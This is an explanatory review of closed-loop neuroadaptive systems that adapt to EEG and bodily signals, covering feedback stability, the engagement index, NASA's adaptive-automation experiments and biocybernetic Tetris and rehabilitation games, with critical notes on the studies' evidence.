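# Closed-loop neuroadaptive interfaces: systems that adapt to brain and body signals, and the risks of the feedback loop

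## How a system adapts to signals from the brain and body

A neuroadaptive system changes its behaviour in real time according to signals from its user's brain or body, without a deliberate command. A flight simulator might return the controls to a pilot whose brain waves suggest wandering attention, or a maths program might offer a hint when a learner's heart rate climbs. Engineers also call this arrangement a biocybernetic loop, and the wider field physiological computing. The idea comes from control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, and NASA researchers built one of the first working examples in the 1990s. Most systems still run only in the laboratory. *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems* (Kulkarni and Kuber, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of systems that sense a mental state and respond to it. It found that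 74 per cent took place entirely in laboratories and that the median study had 20 participants.

The case for building such systems starts from an imbalance in information. A person can look up how much memory a computer is using, but the computer receives only key presses and mouse movements, with no information about whether the person is bored, lost or exhausted. Fairclough (2008), in *Fundamentals of physiological computing*, argued that bodily signals could provide this information continuously and without interrupting anyone. He also recognized that such a system manipulates its user's state (his word, in scare quotes), and that its adjustments can be subtle enough to go unnoticed. Since then, the technology has continued to raise the questions of whether the adaptation helps the user and when it becomes covert influence.

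### Commands, triggers and loops

Many brain-computer interfaces respond to something the user does on purpose. Someone who steers a cursor by imagining a hand movement is using what *Theoretical Perspective on an Ideomotor Brain-Computer Interface* (2021) classes as an active interface. A reactive interface detects which item, for example on a screen, the user has chosen to attend to. A passive interface responds to brain activity that the user does not produce on purpose, and neuroadaptive systems belong to this group. Zander and Krol, in *Human-Computer Interaction*, describe a machine that adapts to the "inferred needs, intentions, or preferences" of its user. Their account centres on the brain, while Fairclough's also includes the heart, skin and muscles, but the loop has the same structure whichever organ supplies the signal.

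A device can also respond to a person's state without being fully neuroadaptive. For example, a headband might detect sleep and then play a fixed sound until morning. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep Modulation*, class such a device as open-loop because what the sleeper's brain does after the sound starts has no effect on the sound. In a closed loop, the system's action changes the user's state, and the system measures the changed state to choose its next action. Liu and colleagues call a sleep device closed-loop only if it monitors the body in real time, its stimulation demonstrably alters sleep, and it keeps adjusting its strategy in response to what it measures. Most devices fail the last requirement. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier review of 148 studies of stimulation during sleep, only 20 of which used closed-loop methods.

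### What the sensors pick up

Five kinds of signal are common. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (Alsanousi and Prabhu, 2026) reviews what each one measures and what else affects it.

| Signal | What it measures | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain, through electrodes on the scalp | Blinks, muscle tension, head movement, poor electrode contact |
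| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface, by means of light | Blood flow in the scalp, changes in circulation throughout the body |
| Heart rate and its beat-to-beat variability | The balance between the nervous system's accelerating and calming influences on the heart | Exercise, temperature, breathing, emotion |
| Skin conductance | Sweat-gland activity, a sign of bodily arousal | Stress, exertion, movement, room temperature |
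| Pupil size | Arousal and attentional effort | Ambient light, direction of gaze |

A wristband can record heart rate and skin conductance all day, but both follow general arousal, whatever its cause. EEG and fNIRS track thinking more closely but work poorly when people move about. Alsanousi and Prabhu report that the brain activity measured by fNIRS may fall again at very high workload, possibly because people tire or give up. A low reading can therefore come from someone with too little to do or far too much.

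The choice of measure within a signal also matters. Alsanousi and Prabhu discuss a driving simulation with 892 people in which average heart rate distinguished easy from demanding conditions better than heart-rate variability, a more sophisticated statistic.

### One turn of the loop

Freeman (1995) described one whole loop in detail in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, a report to NASA. The 36 volunteers wore electrode caps while they used a joystick to cancel out the drift of a moving target. At times the computer took over the tracking and they only watched.

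The sensors were four electrodes over the top and upper back of the head. The next step is to clean the signal, because scalp voltages are tiny, and blinks, clenched muscles and mains wiring all leave larger traces in the recording. Filters remove frequencies of no interest, commonly everything outside 1 to 40 cycles per second (hertz, Hz), and software discards or repairs stretches that look like a blink or a jerk of the head. Repairs are much easier to make after recording than live. Only a handful of the systems in Kulkarni and Kuber's review corrected such faults during operation, and none was shown to clean its signal reliably under realistic noise.

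From the cleaned signal the computer calculates a feature, a number that summarises it. Freeman's computer measured power, meaning the strength of the oscillation, in three frequency bands: theta (4 to 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz) and beta (13 to 22 Hz, though many laboratories extend it to 30). Very roughly, beta goes with alertness and active processing, while alpha and theta tend to grow when a person drifts off. The engagement index puts the three together:

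engagement index = β / (α + θ)

The engagement index is beta power divided by the sum of alpha and theta power. If theta is 6, alpha 4 and beta 5, the index is 5 / (4 + 6) = 0.5. If alpha then drops to 2 and the others stay the same, the index rises to 5 / 8, or about 0.63. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, chose this ratio from several candidates because it performed best in a running closed loop. Freeman tested it again alongside two simpler ratios.

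Next, the system estimates the user's state from the feature. Freeman averaged the index over a 40-second window, updated it every two seconds, and considered only whether it was rising or falling, treating a rise as increasing engagement. Other designers set a threshold, such as a heart rate 20 per cent above the last reading, or train a classifier on examples. In Kulkarni and Kuber's sample, 16 studies used machine learning and eight used thresholds.

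A rule or a model then links the estimated state to an action. In one of Freeman's two conditions, the system switched the joystick on and gave the tracking task to the volunteer when the index fell, and switched the joystick off and gave the task to the computer when the index rose. Two seconds later the computer recalculated the index, and by then the EEG came from a volunteer whose task had changed. Other systems might respond by giving a hint, raising the difficulty, changing the music or offering a few words of sympathy.

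Freeman's loop always applied the same rule. In *A Closed-Loop Perspective on Human-Computer Symbiosis*, Fairclough describes a more ambitious design called second-order adaptation. For example, a system detects frustration and offers help. If the signs of frustration persist, it tries calming music instead and checks again. Over weeks, it records which responses work on this particular person and favours those. The system could come to suit its user this way, but it could also build up a detailed record of what influences them.

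### Feedback in a small model

Suppose that a person's engagement is a number x, and that the designer wants to hold it at 0.6. At every turn the system acts in proportion to the remaining gap:

x(next) = x + k(0.6 − x)

The gain k sets how strongly the system reacts. Liu and colleagues give the general form from control theory, u = K[r − y], where the action u depends on the difference between the desired value r and the measured value y. The table shows four turns of the model from a starting value of 0.2.

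| Setting | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| k = 0.5, sign reversed | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.75 | −1.43 |
| k = 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.29 | −0.23 |
| k = 0.5, sensor reads 0.2 too high | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.388 |

With k = 0.5, the gap halves at each turn and the person settles at the target. This is called negative feedback, though "negative" does not mean bad. The adaptation pushes the measured state back toward a target, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

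Reversing the sign produces positive feedback, which pushes the state further in the direction it is already moving. A person who starts below 0.6 keeps falling and does not recover, while one who starts at 0.7 climbs to 0.75, then 0.83, then 0.94. Real people have a floor and a ceiling, so the change ends in boredom or total absorption. Freeman also tested this version. When the index rose, the volunteer kept using the joystick. When it fell, the computer took over, which leaves a bored person with even less to do.

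For a pilot, the choice between negative and positive feedback seems obvious. Fairclough thought it less obvious for games and learning, where a comfortable equilibrium is nearly the opposite of what people want. A loop that raises its target as a player becomes absorbed uses positive feedback to stretch the player's skill, and he suggested alternating it with periods of negative feedback so the player can consolidate. He also worried about negative loops that work too well. Frustration is part of how people learn, and fatigue is a useful warning, so he wanted systems to let users feel an unpleasant state before intervening.

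In the row with k = 2.2, negative feedback fails because it is too strong. Each turn of the loop multiplies the gap between the state and the target by 1 − k, here −1.2, so the state overshoots the target and ends up a fifth further away on the other side. In this model, any gain above 2 makes the gap grow with each turn. Designers don't fully control the gain because it depends on how strongly a person reacts to each change. That reaction differs between people and weakens as they get used to the changes.

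Acting on old readings makes the system unstable at lower gains. If it uses the reading from one turn earlier, the limit on k falls from 2 to 1. A gain of 1.2, which settles quickly with fresh readings, now sends x through 0.68, 1.16, 1.06, 0.39, −0.16, 0.08, 1.00 and 1.62, in growing oscillations. An index that averages the last 40 seconds is always somewhat out of date. Only nine of the 27 studies that Kulkarni and Kuber reviewed quantified the system's delay.

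The last row worries me most. The sensor reads 0.2 too high, so the system brings the reading to its target of 0.6 while the person ends up at 0.4. Nothing oscillates or runs away, and the log shows a smooth approach to the target. Adjusting the gain, k, changes only how fast the person reaches 0.4, because the final level depends on the sensor's error. Only a measurement from outside the loop could expose the fault.

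### Why the estimated state is the weak link

Every real system has some version of that error, because no sensor measures engagement or frustration directly. The system acts on a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the state it is meant to track. Fairclough imagines a tutoring program that infers frustration from blood pressure and offers help when the pressure rises. Frustration does raise blood pressure, but so does an enjoyable challenge, and the program would then interrupt a learner when things were going well.

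Ideally, each signal would correspond to a single mental state. Fairclough found that such one-to-one matches were very rare in the literature, and even rarer outside the laboratory. In Kulkarni and Kuber's summary, alpha power and pupil dilation each change with six different mental states, and only a few markers correspond to just one.

The engagement index has this problem because of how it is calculated. Clenching the jaw can add beta power from muscle activity alone. With the earlier values, which gave an index of 0.5, an extra 1.25 units of beta raises it to 0.63, the same value that the fall in alpha produced. Hard thinking can lower the index. Alsanousi and Prabhu report that mental load tends to raise theta power, especially toward the front of the head, and theta is in the denominator. *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* (2026) found that frontal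 theta rose with the difficulty of a memory task while alpha at the back of the head hardly changed. If theta alone rises from 6 to 8, the index drops to 0.42, and a person who is working harder counts as less engaged. This matters less for Freeman's electrodes, which sat further back.

Researchers disagree about what the ratio indicates. Kulkarni and Kuber list it as the most common single measure of workload, and elsewhere in the same review as a marker of engagement. Workload and engagement are different, since a very demanding task produces little workload in someone who has stopped trying, as Stephens, Dehais and colleagues point out in *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*. *Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026) cautiously uses "engagement index" only as the name of a calculation.

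Adding sensors helps up to a point. Fairclough proposed tracking distress alongside engagement, which distinguishes disengaged users who are overwhelmed and need an easier task from those who are bored and need a harder one. A system with a single scale treats both the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. But agreement between sensors can mislead. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, notes that several measures may change together because they share an artifact, or because they all respond to the same unspecific demand. A model that treats them as independent evidence becomes overconfident.

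A system's estimate of a mental state is hard to check because there is no gold standard to compare it with, and better hardware won't fix that. Researchers can ask people how they feel, but people report imperfectly and the question interrupts them. Researchers can also induce a state, for instance by making a computer mouse respond sluggishly to frustrate the user. Fairclough objects that a classifier that passes such a test has learned to tell a sluggish mouse from a normal one, and may fail to detect frustration with a maths problem.

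Some studies define a user's state from the signal itself, which Kulkarni and Kuber call circular validation. For example, a team might label every stretch of EEG with high theta as "high workload", train a model on features that include theta, and report how often the model recovers the labels. The model could score very well even if theta had nothing to do with workload. Testing against independent evidence, such as task errors or a separate questionnaire, avoids this problem, but Kulkarni and Kuber conclude that performance against such measures remains largely unknown.

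Test scores can also overstate how well a system works when its test data resemble its training data too closely. Booth, Mehmood and Zeinali (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Workload Classification*, trained many models to grade the difficulty of mental arithmetic from EEG, heart signals and pupil size, with usable data from 16 people. Their best balanced accuracy, the average success rate across categories, was 0.635. When they cut the same six-second trials into overlapping three-second pieces, it rose to 0.718. The gains were much larger in tests on people whose data the models had already trained on than in tests on new people. Kulkarni and Kuber describe another study in which a model that combined EEG and fNIRS scored 99 per cent on people it had trained on and 65 per cent on new ones (by the F1 measure, which balances false alarms against misses).

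The estimates can still be useful because, as Fairclough argued, a signal only has to be good enough for a particular job. Telling a drowsy driver from an alert one is much easier than telling anger from fear, and a mistaken hint does less harm than a mistaken change of control.

### From a reading to a reason for acting

Even an accurate estimate of a person's state doesn't determine how a system should respond. Vogl, who works at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, separates four claims that people often conflate. For a pilot approaching a runway, the first is an observation that her gaze has narrowed and her radio replies have slowed. The second is a claim about her state, that she is overloaded. The third is a forecast that she will stray from the flight path within 30 seconds. The fourth is a claim about the benefit of intervening, that she won't stray if the system postpones a minor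 reminder. Each claim needs its own evidence because none proves the next. Narrowed gaze may reflect fatigue or concentration, an overloaded pilot may still fly accurately, and a pilot who is about to stray may do so even if the reminder is postponed.

A system can make an accurate forecast and still take an action that doesn't help. A forecast describes what will happen if conditions continue, but the system's action changes those conditions, as well as the signals it will use for its next decision. If the pilot's flying improves after the system postpones the reminder, the improvement might have happened anyway, because she may have recovered by herself or the difficult moment may have passed.

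Vogl proposes that a system stop at any claim it cannot support. In his hypothetical example, the signals cannot distinguish a pilot's fatigue from effort, so the system does not label her state. It forecasts the deviation directly from her flying, behaviour and physiology, then takes only the smallest permitted step and leaves the flight controls unchanged. Skipping the label removes one weak inference, but the forecast and the intervention still need testing, and Vogl presents the scheme as a framework whose value has not yet been shown.

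A system that compares people with their own baseline has to update that baseline as they learn and tire. Vogl warns that a system that updates too readily will treat growing fatigue as normal and stop detecting it. Stephens and colleagues add that long exposure to a loop can train the user's body, so that the signals shift because of the system itself.

Testing whether adaptation helps requires comparing people who receive it with people who receive no adaptation, or who receive changes unconnected to their own signals. Ten of the 27 studies in Kulkarni and Kuber's review had no control condition. They compared people before and after, so they could not separate the effect of the loop from the effect of practice.

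## NASA's loop for keeping pilots engaged

An airline pilot spends much of a flight monitoring the automation and has to take over on the rare occasions when it fails. Long periods of monitoring lead to boredom and complacency, and pilots who have not flown by hand for a while often make mistakes just after taking back control. NASA researchers used the phrase "hazardous states of awareness" for the daydreaming, spacing out and narrowed attention described in aviation incident reports. *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques* (Prinzel, Pope and Freeman, 2001) links these states to operators overlooking or neglecting what an automated system is doing.

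The NASA group's remedy was adaptive automation, in which control of a task passes back and forth between person and computer as conditions change. Flight events or the pilot's mistakes could trigger each handover, but a pilot who is only monitoring does little that a computer could assess, so the group used EEG.

When the index fell, the loop that Pope and colleagues built gave the operator more manual work, as did Freeman's later version. Pope's team presented their loop as a way to test designs for automated flight decks. An engineer could run it with a volunteer, wait for it to settle, and count the tasks that were still manual. The loop could also control the automation live, as it did in the later experiments.

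### Choosing an index by closing the loop

Pope and colleagues first needed a numerical measure of engagement for the loop. To choose one, they let each candidate control the switching and watched how the loop behaved, rather than comparing it with independent signs of engagement such as questionnaires or missed signals. They tried seven definitions, four as real candidates and three as experimental controls.

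Suppose that tracking a target by hand raises the index and watching the computer do it lowers the index. Under negative feedback, each handover soon triggers the next, so the task switches between manual and automatic in short, regular cycles. Under positive feedback, each mode tends to sustain itself, so the periods in each mode are longer and vary more in length. If the index is unrelated to the task, the two rules should produce the same amount of switching. The best index is therefore the one that produces the largest difference in switching between the two rules, which was the engagement index.

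The test shows that the loop can control the index, because changing the task moves the index quickly and in the expected direction, but it doesn't show that the index measures engagement. A motion sensor on the wrist would pass easily. Its reading would rise whenever the person worked the joystick and fall whenever the computer took over, so it would cycle quickly under negative feedback and stick under positive feedback, even if the person was thinking about something else throughout. Freeman himself later raised a related worry, that tracking involves continuous hand movement and nobody knew how that affected the system.

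The evidence was also limited. Pope and colleagues tested six people and, according to Freeman, reported only the switching, not how well anyone performed.

### Does the loop improve performance?

Freeman's 1995 experiment, at Old Dominion University in Virginia, also measured performance. He split 36 volunteers equally among three ratios: the winning ratio, beta/alpha, and 1/alpha. Each volunteer completed three 16-minute runs in which negative and positive feedback alternated every four minutes. With the winning ratio, the task switched more often under negative feedback than under positive feedback in all three runs. The other two ratios showed no consistent pattern, though the task tended to switch slightly more often under positive feedback.

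Tracking error averaged 11.07 under negative feedback, 8 per cent lower than the 12.03 under positive feedback. The error is a root-mean-square score, an average distance from the centre of the screen that gives extra weight to large misses. Technical problems left tracking data for only 18 people. The improvement did not depend significantly on which ratio ran the loop. If it came from following people's engagement, the ratios that failed the switching test should have helped less, but with six people per ratio, the experiment could easily have missed such a difference.

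Freeman's system ignored the level of the index, so a drowsy person whose reading had just risen from very low counted as increasingly engaged and lost manual control. The group therefore began comparing the index with each person's own baseline. In *Evaluation of a Psychophysiologically Controlled Adaptive Automation System*, Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2000) tested both rules in longer sessions and found that tracking was better under negative feedback with either rule.

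Positive feedback is a poor baseline for these comparisons because it drives people toward the extremes, so negative feedback could do better than it without helping anyone. Negative feedback also produces more switches, and frequent switching may itself be useful. In an earlier study by Scallen, Hancock and Duley, six pilots tracked better when a task switched between manual and automatic control every 15 seconds than every 30 or 60. The switches followed a fixed schedule and didn't use brain signals.

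### Replaying one person's switches to another

Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, addressed both weaknesses with yoked controls, participants who receive the same sequence of changes as someone in the loop, regardless of their own signals. Twelve students worked with a loop that followed their own EEG, for 16 minutes under negative feedback and 16 under positive. Twelve others each received a replay of one of those students' switches, and a third group of 12 got a matching number of switches at random. Everyone tracked the target while counting occasional high tones among low ones, then rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire covering factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration.

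| Group | Tracking error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Own EEG controls the switches | 8.55 | 63.70 |
| Yoked: replay of another person's switches | 11.06 | 88.04 |
| Random switches | 10.45 | 88.50 |

People in the loop made 23 per cent less error than their yoked partners, who had the joystick at the same moments. The benefit came with negative feedback, where the loop group tracked better than any other combination of group and feedback and scored 94.32 on tone counting, compared with 83 to 88 for the others. This is the best evidence from the NASA programme that the switches have to be timed to the person's own brain signal.

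The tracking result is less certain than it appears in the table, because the difference between the groups barely reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The F value (the test statistic) was 3.31, and 3.28 was needed.

Prinzel and colleagues also report inconsistent workload figures. They attribute ratings of 72.50 under negative feedback and 87.66 under positive feedback to the loop group, but those average 80.08, far above the group's stated mean of 63.70. The average of all three groups is exactly 80.08, so the two ratings almost certainly describe everyone together. If the other groups rated both sessions about the same, as the analysis implies, the loop group must have rated negative feedback at about 41 and positive feedback at about 86. That 45-point difference would be a very large effect for a change in the timing of joystick handovers.

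Prinzel first described this experiment in his doctoral dissertation, *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* (1998). *Effects of a psychophysiological system for adaptive automation on performance* (Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues, 2003) is a later journal article with the same three groups. The three publications appear to report one set of 36 people, so it is easy to count the experiment more than once.

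Under positive feedback, the EEG index averaged 11.91 while people tracked by hand and 8.10 while the computer tracked. Under negative feedback, it averaged 8.23 by hand and 11.45 on automatic. Prinzel and colleagues treat this reversal as support for the EEG's ability to tell levels of task load apart. But the system chose the mode according to the index. Under negative feedback, it switched people to manual tracking when the index was low, so the manual periods were bound to contain low readings. Random numbers in place of the EEG readings would produce much the same reversal.

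Averaging over the two rules roughly cancels this sorting, leaving 10.07 for manual tracking and 9.78 for automatic. The overall effect of task mode was not significant. The switching counts show more clearly that the task had a modest influence on the EEG, because a random signal would cause equally frequent switching under both rules. The system switched an average of 68.92 times under negative feedback (about once every 14 seconds) and 50.83 times under positive feedback (about once every 19 seconds).

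### Two experiments where the replay did as well

Pilots on long flights mostly watch, rather than steer by hand as in a tracking task. Freeman (2000), in *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters*, therefore tried the loop on a monitoring task. Seventy people in seven groups watched pairs of vertical lines flash on a screen for 40 minutes and looked for the occasional taller pair. The task had no joystick, so the system changed how often the lines appeared. Under negative feedback, they appeared 60 times a minute when the index fell well below the person's baseline, six times a minute when it rose well above, and 20 times a minute in between.

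By the last ten minutes, the negative-feedback group was detecting more targets than the positive-feedback and random groups. Its yoked partners, who received the same sequence of paces regardless of their own EEG, also improved and performed similarly. Freeman suggested that the sequence itself might produce a useful state of arousal, but he wanted a replication before drawing that conclusion. If he was right, a designer could record one good sequence and play it to everyone, without electrodes.

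Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used a joystick again and added more tasks. Participants tracked a target, managed fuel levels in a set of tanks, and watched gauges for failures that an automated system had missed. They also had to remember the readings on a panel of other displays, which the researchers tested by blanking the screen and asking for five of them. Half the participants had a negative-feedback loop driven by their own EEG, and half were yoked. The researchers dropped four people who could not do the tasks and analysed data from 36.

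The loop made no significant difference to tracking, fuel management, gauge monitoring or workload. Tracking error was slightly lower in the yoked group, at 28.1 against 29.8 in the loop group. In the memory test, the loop helped people whose questionnaire answers showed a trusting, complacent attitude to automation. Those in the loop group remembered the displays about as well as less complacent people did, while those in the yoked group remembered them poorly.

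Bailey and colleagues explain the contrast with earlier gains by noting that Freeman's group compared negative feedback with positive feedback, which was meant to destabilise people. This explains Freeman's tracking results, but not the 23 per cent advantage over yoked partners in Prinzel's study. The extra tasks may have mattered, and individual scores varied so widely that Bailey's experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, Bailey's and Prinzel's experiments made nearly the same comparison and got different results, so the size of any benefit from the brain signal is uncertain.

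### Training people to steady their own signal

People track badly for a while after each handover gives them back the joystick. Prinzel and other colleagues had found that adaptive switching helped when engagement was very low or very high and hurt in the middle range. Prinzel, Pope and Freeman therefore trained people to keep their own engagement steady, so that the system would need to intervene less often. They used neurofeedback, which shows people a measure of their own brain activity so that they learn to change it.

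Researchers divided 18 students into three groups of six. During two half-hour training sessions, students in the first group saw their engagement level on a scale from one to six and tried to keep it at three or four. In the second session, a tone prompted them to guess their level before seeing it, and all of them reached 70 per cent accuracy. The second group got sham feedback, a display that appeared to come from their own signals but was wrong by one level. The third group got no feedback.

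A week later, everyone did the tracking task for 30 minutes with the loop running and the display off. The system switched a person to a harder manual version of the task when their index was very low and gave the task to the computer when it was very high. Otherwise, the person did an easy manual version.

| Result | Trained | Sham feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 2.03 | 7.77 | 6.62 |
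| Tracking error just after a handover | 9.87 | 16.89 | 15.43 |
| Workload rating | 38.00 | 58.66 | 66.66 |
| Task switches | 19.00 | 40.50 | 40.33 |

The trained group made less than a third of the error of either other group, with half as many switches. The result is striking, but it comes from six people. The trained students saw their true tracking scores and engagement levels, while the sham group saw false versions of both. No group received accurate tracking scores alone, so the experiment cannot show how much the brain signal contributed. The three groups tracked equally well in a five-minute practice before the test, which is evidence against a simple difference in joystick skill.

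In 1995, the group took frequent switching as the sign of a good index, but by this stage it aimed to make switching unnecessary.

Prinzel and colleagues expected that a trained user might also learn to control the division of work deliberately, by producing the EEG pattern that makes the computer take a larger share. The EEG would then work as a command, and a low engagement reading might mean only that the pilot wanted more to do.

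### A brain signal or a button?

If people can learn to control the switching through their EEG, they could also do it by pressing a button. Engineers call a system adaptable if only its user can change the level of automation, and Bailey and colleagues tested one in a second experiment with the same tasks. Participants could press the space bar to hand the tracking task to the computer for ten seconds, as often as they liked. Each had a yoked partner who received the same handovers but could not control them. The table compares the four groups from the two experiments, each with data from about 18 people.

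| What switched the tracking task | Tracking error | Fuel-management error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own EEG | 29.8 | 159.8 | 58.6 |
| Replay of someone else's EEG-driven switches | 28.1 | 146.3 | 63.3 |
| The person's own button presses | 33.6 | 182.8 | 73.5 |
| Replay of someone else's button presses | 27.2 | 127.7 | 60.5 |

People with the button managed the fuel significantly worse than their yoked partners and reported a significantly higher workload. Bailey and colleagues conclude that deciding when to ask for help is itself a task that draws attention away from the others. Most participants hardly used the help, typically leaving the tracking on automatic for about 7 per cent of the time, although a few did so for up to 40 per cent. Those who pressed the button most also tracked worst, but they may have pressed it because they were struggling.

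Bailey and colleagues compared the two experiments and found one significant difference: the EEG group rated its workload 20.3 per cent lower than the button group did. They call this a distinct advantage for brain-based systems. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because both yoked groups also reported workloads near 60, though their systems did not respond to them. The EEG group benefited mostly from not having to decide when to press a button, and a timer might have given them the same benefit.

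The button was also clumsy. Each press gave ten seconds of automation, the average length of an automated period in the EEG experiment, so a person who wanted a minute's rest had to press it six times. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that longer periods, or periods chosen by the user, might have worked better.

Their results are evidence against making a busy operator request every short burst of help, but they do not show that the computer should have the final say. Scerbo, one of the researchers, had proposed a scheme in which a fully adaptive system lets either the person or the computer start a change. Neither experiment tested that arrangement, for example by letting the computer take over the tracking while the operator kept a button to take it back.

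Workload ratings also don't measure whether people understand what the system is doing. Pilots in an earlier survey had complained that advanced automation kept them out of the loop and forced them to watch it constantly. The 18 students in the training study were thoroughly briefed, and knew that the system measured six levels of engagement and which levels brought the hard task or the automatic one. Yet in interviews afterwards, those without real neurofeedback said they had not known when or why the task switched. Some got the hard version, which meant the system had classed them as disengaged, when they did not feel disengaged. They also did not know how to raise their engagement and change the task back.

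## Games and lessons that adjust their difficulty

NASA's loops changed how much work a pilot had, whereas a game or lesson can change how hard the work is, speeding up for someone who finds it too easy and easing off for someone who is overwhelmed. Many games already do this using the player's score, without any sensors. A body signal is worth adding only if it reveals something the score doesn't, such as boredom in a player who is still doing well.

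### A Tetris that tracks effort

Ewing, Fairclough and Gilleade (2016), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Game that Uses EEG Measures*, built a version of Tetris based on the motivational intensity model, a psychological theory that predicts that effort rises with difficulty until success seems out of reach, then drops sharply. Low effort can therefore mean that the game is either too easy or too hard, so the team looked for separate signals of effort and of the game's demands.

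In their first study, 20 people played three-minute games at three speeds while wearing 64 electrodes. About 22 pieces fell at the low speed, 66 at the high speed and 217 at the excessive speed, where players completed only about 3 per cent of the rows. Theta power at the front of the head was greatest at the high speed, as were players' ratings of their own motivation. Upper alpha power (10.5 to 13 Hz) fell with each increase in speed. The team therefore used frontal theta to estimate effort and upper alpha, recorded further back on the head, to estimate demand.

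| Frontal theta | Upper alpha | State the system infers | Change to the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Boredom: low effort, low demand | Blocks fall faster |
| Falls | Falls | Overload: low effort, high demand | Blocks fall more slowly |
| Any other pattern | Any other pattern | Engaged, or "in the zone" | None |

The evidence for these two signals has weaknesses. Upper alpha also fell when players could win coins, so it responds to reward as well as to demand. For theta, the researchers picked the narrow band that changed most with difficulty in each person's recording, which makes the link look stronger than it would in a band chosen beforehand. The live system used the whole range from 4 to 8 Hz for everyone. It also measured changes from a baseline recorded during a relaxing video, whereas the first study had compared one speed of play with another.

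In the second study, the system checked both signals every five seconds. To change the speed, the signals had to move from the baseline by 100 per cent in the liberal version, 150 per cent in the moderate version and 200 per cent in the conservative version. Pilot players had preferred small changes with no display of the speed, so the team made the adaptation covert. In a fourth, manual version, players called out "higher" or "lower" and an experimenter behind a screen adjusted the speed. Ten people played each version for five minutes, always starting at the slowest speed.

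| Version | Speed increases | Speed decreases | Restarts after losing | Average difficulty (1 to 10) | Immersion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 63.6 | 43.2 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 64.7 |
| Moderate | 41.7 | 56.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 65.5 |
| Liberal | 28.6 | 62.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 66.1 |
| Manual | 9.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 73.9 |

The liberal version kept classifying players as overloaded when they were playing close to the slowest speed. Ewing and colleagues suspect that this inference was wrong, and that a joint fall of about 100 per cent in theta and alpha may mean low effort with little to process. The conservative version was supposed to intervene least, but it made the most adjustments and pushed players above the level they chose for themselves. The reported totals range from 91 to 107 adjustments in five minutes, but a check every five seconds allows only 60, so either the counts or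 the stated timing must be wrong.

Players found the conservative version more alerting than the liberal one. No other difference in mood or immersion was significant, though the manual version had the highest average immersion. Most people using the manual version raised the speed early to a level they liked and then left it there. The team notes that the comparison with the manual version is unfair, because having control itself makes a task more engaging. They recommend comparing a loop against random changes or a yoked control.

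### Against ordinary Tetris

*Dynamic Threshold Selection for a Biocybernetic Loop in an Adaptive Video Game* (Labonte-Lemoyne, Courtemanche and colleagues, 2018) compared two such loops with the ordinary game, which speeds up as the player clears rows. Sixteen people played the three versions for 15 minutes each. One loop used upper alpha with fixed triggers. The other also used the player's facial expression. If the player looked less happy in the two seconds after a speed change than in the two seconds before it, the system made the trigger for that change harder to reach.

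Both loops made the game too easy. On a scale of 15 speeds, the average speed was 12.5 in ordinary Tetris, 6.2 with fixed triggers and 8.9 with the face-reading system. Players lost less often in the loops but scored less, and with fixed triggers they felt more competent and less challenged. The team had meant to copy the conservative version of the earlier game, but they set their triggers at a 100 per cent change in alpha, defined as a doubling or halving. The earlier game had used that figure in its liberal version, which had also slowed the game too much.

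The face-reading system failed more dramatically. Its repeated corrections pushed some lower triggers above the upper ones and others below zero, though alpha power can't be negative. Nine of the 16 people spent long stretches at the slowest speed and ten at the fastest, and some did both.

In their review, Kulkarni and Kuber cite this experiment as a case where adapting to workload increased negative feelings, which they attribute to frustration at repeated changes in difficulty. The experimenters' abstract and discussion support that reading. But in their results section, they report that players rated ordinary Tetris "more negatively than in the two other conditions". The two statements may refer to different scales of the questionnaire, but the experimenters don't explain the conflict. The safer conclusion is that neither loop improved on the ordinary game.

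### Heart rate, skin and a robot arm

*Improving Challenge/Skill Ratio in a Multimodal Interface* (Rodriguez-Guerrero, Knaepen and colleagues, 2017) describes a game designed with physical rehabilitation in mind and tested on 11 healthy volunteers. The player moves a robot's handle, against resistance from the robot, to catch falling droplets in a virtual cup. The system adjusts how fast the droplets fall and whether the robot pushes the player's hand toward the target, based on heart rate, two measures of skin conductance, and whether the player has just caught or missed two droplets in a row.

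The volunteers first played a calibration game without help, in which the droplets sped up after every catch and slowed down after every miss. After a rest, they played for five minutes with the loop running. Average scores rose from 30 to 57. On a nine-point scale, ratings of pleasure rose from 4.1 to 8.2 and ratings of control from 3.7 to 8.1.

These gains are weak evidence that the body signals helped. The calibration game always came first and was designed to push everyone to the limit of their skill, and only the second game included a robot that helped. The team also compared the loop with their earlier system, which adjusted only the robot's help. The new loop had higher pleasure ratings (8.2 against 6.3) and a slightly lower score (57 against 63). But both systems used heart rate and skin conductance, so the comparison can't show what those signals added.

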